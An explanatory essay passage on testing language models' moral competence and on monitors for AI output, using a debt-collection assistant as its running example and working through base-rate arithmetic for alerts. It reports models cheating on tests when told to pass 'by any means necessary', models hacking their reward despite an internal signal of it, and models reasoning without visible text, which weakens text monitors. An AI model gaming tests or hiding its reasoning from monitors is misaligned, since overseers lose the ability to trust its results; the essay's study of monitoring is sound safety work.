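Behaviour can provide some evidence. In their *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A collector that writes gently to everyone might perform well without being competent. They argue that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", according to UAB, one author's university. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar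 likewise argue that checking whether a model's verdicts match people's may not adequately test its moral reasoning.

Newer models do better at one part of moral competence. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed the number of features listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

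This method avoids using one language model to grade another, which would assume that the grader already has the ability under test. However, it measures only consistency, so a model that overlooks dignity both with and without the distractions gets a perfect score, as does one that gives the same generic answer every time. Averaging can also hide a single omission. If seven of eight features have close matches at 0.88 and the eighth is missing, with a best match of 0.61, the average is still 0.85.

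Both studies by Kilov and colleagues asked the models to look for morally relevant features. A collector has to notice them while doing another job, and no study covered here tests that directly. The tester could give the collector the same files twice, once asking it to list the morally relevant features and once asking only for a letter. If it lists the job loss in 95% of files but takes account of it in only 30% of letters, its ability to answer moral questions is weak evidence of how it will write letters.

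### Why most alerts may be wrong

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 letters humiliate their readers, and a monitor catches 95% of them with false alarms on 1% of the rest. It flags 95 humiliating letters and 999 acceptable ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are right. In general, the share of correct alerts is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

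where π is the share of relevant cases, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

The same formula applies to Jiang and colleagues' monitor. The model cheated in 16% to 22% of the test attempts when its prompts told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary", but only about 1% of the time with a neutral prompt.

| Monitor | Relevant cases | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts |
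|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, with prompts that encourage it | 20% | 99% | 1% | 96% |
| Cheating, with a neutral prompt | 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Humiliating letters (invented) | 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 9% |

The second row assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates don't change with the prompt, which may be optimistic.

A monitor with 9% correct alerts is still useful, because staff read 1,094 letters instead of 100,000 and find 95 of the 100 bad ones. The greater danger is mistaking a monitor with no information about dignity for a useful one. If a monitor flagged 1% of letters at random, it would produce 1,000 alerts, of which about one would be right. The lender can't tell the two monitors apart by counting alerts, so someone has to read the flagged letters and record how many are humiliating.

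A second check can raise the share of correct alerts. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 86 humiliating letters and 50 acceptable ones remain flagged, and 63% of those alerts are correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second model built on the same base might confirm the first one's errors and miss the same letters.

### Monitors in use, and whether to feel reassured

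Developers already run monitors that read activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind that monitor for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not for a model's own misaligned behaviour. By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering networks towards practical safety problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described in December 2025.

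*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to catch. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. That caution should apply even more to a dignity monitor, which has no published track record.

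Finding a value concept in a model gives some reason for reassurance. A model can't take hardship into account if it has no information about it, and instructions, penalties and monitors can make use of that information if it is present. Meek and colleagues' written principles worked without retraining, presumably because the model could already recognise what they prohibited.

Finding a value concept in a model may not be reassuring. In the same experiments, Goodfire's models carried a clear signal of reward hacking and still hacked the reward in at least half of their attempts. Information about hardship also helps a debt-collection model exploit it, so finding the concept could be bad news if the reward favours pressure. And a manager who hears that the model "understands" hardship may decide that fewer people need to read its letters.

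A positive probe result suggests that a monitor is worth building, but the lender can infer very little from it about how the collector will treat people. The lender should reduce human review only after ablation, matched letters and random checks show that debtors who lost their jobs get better terms.
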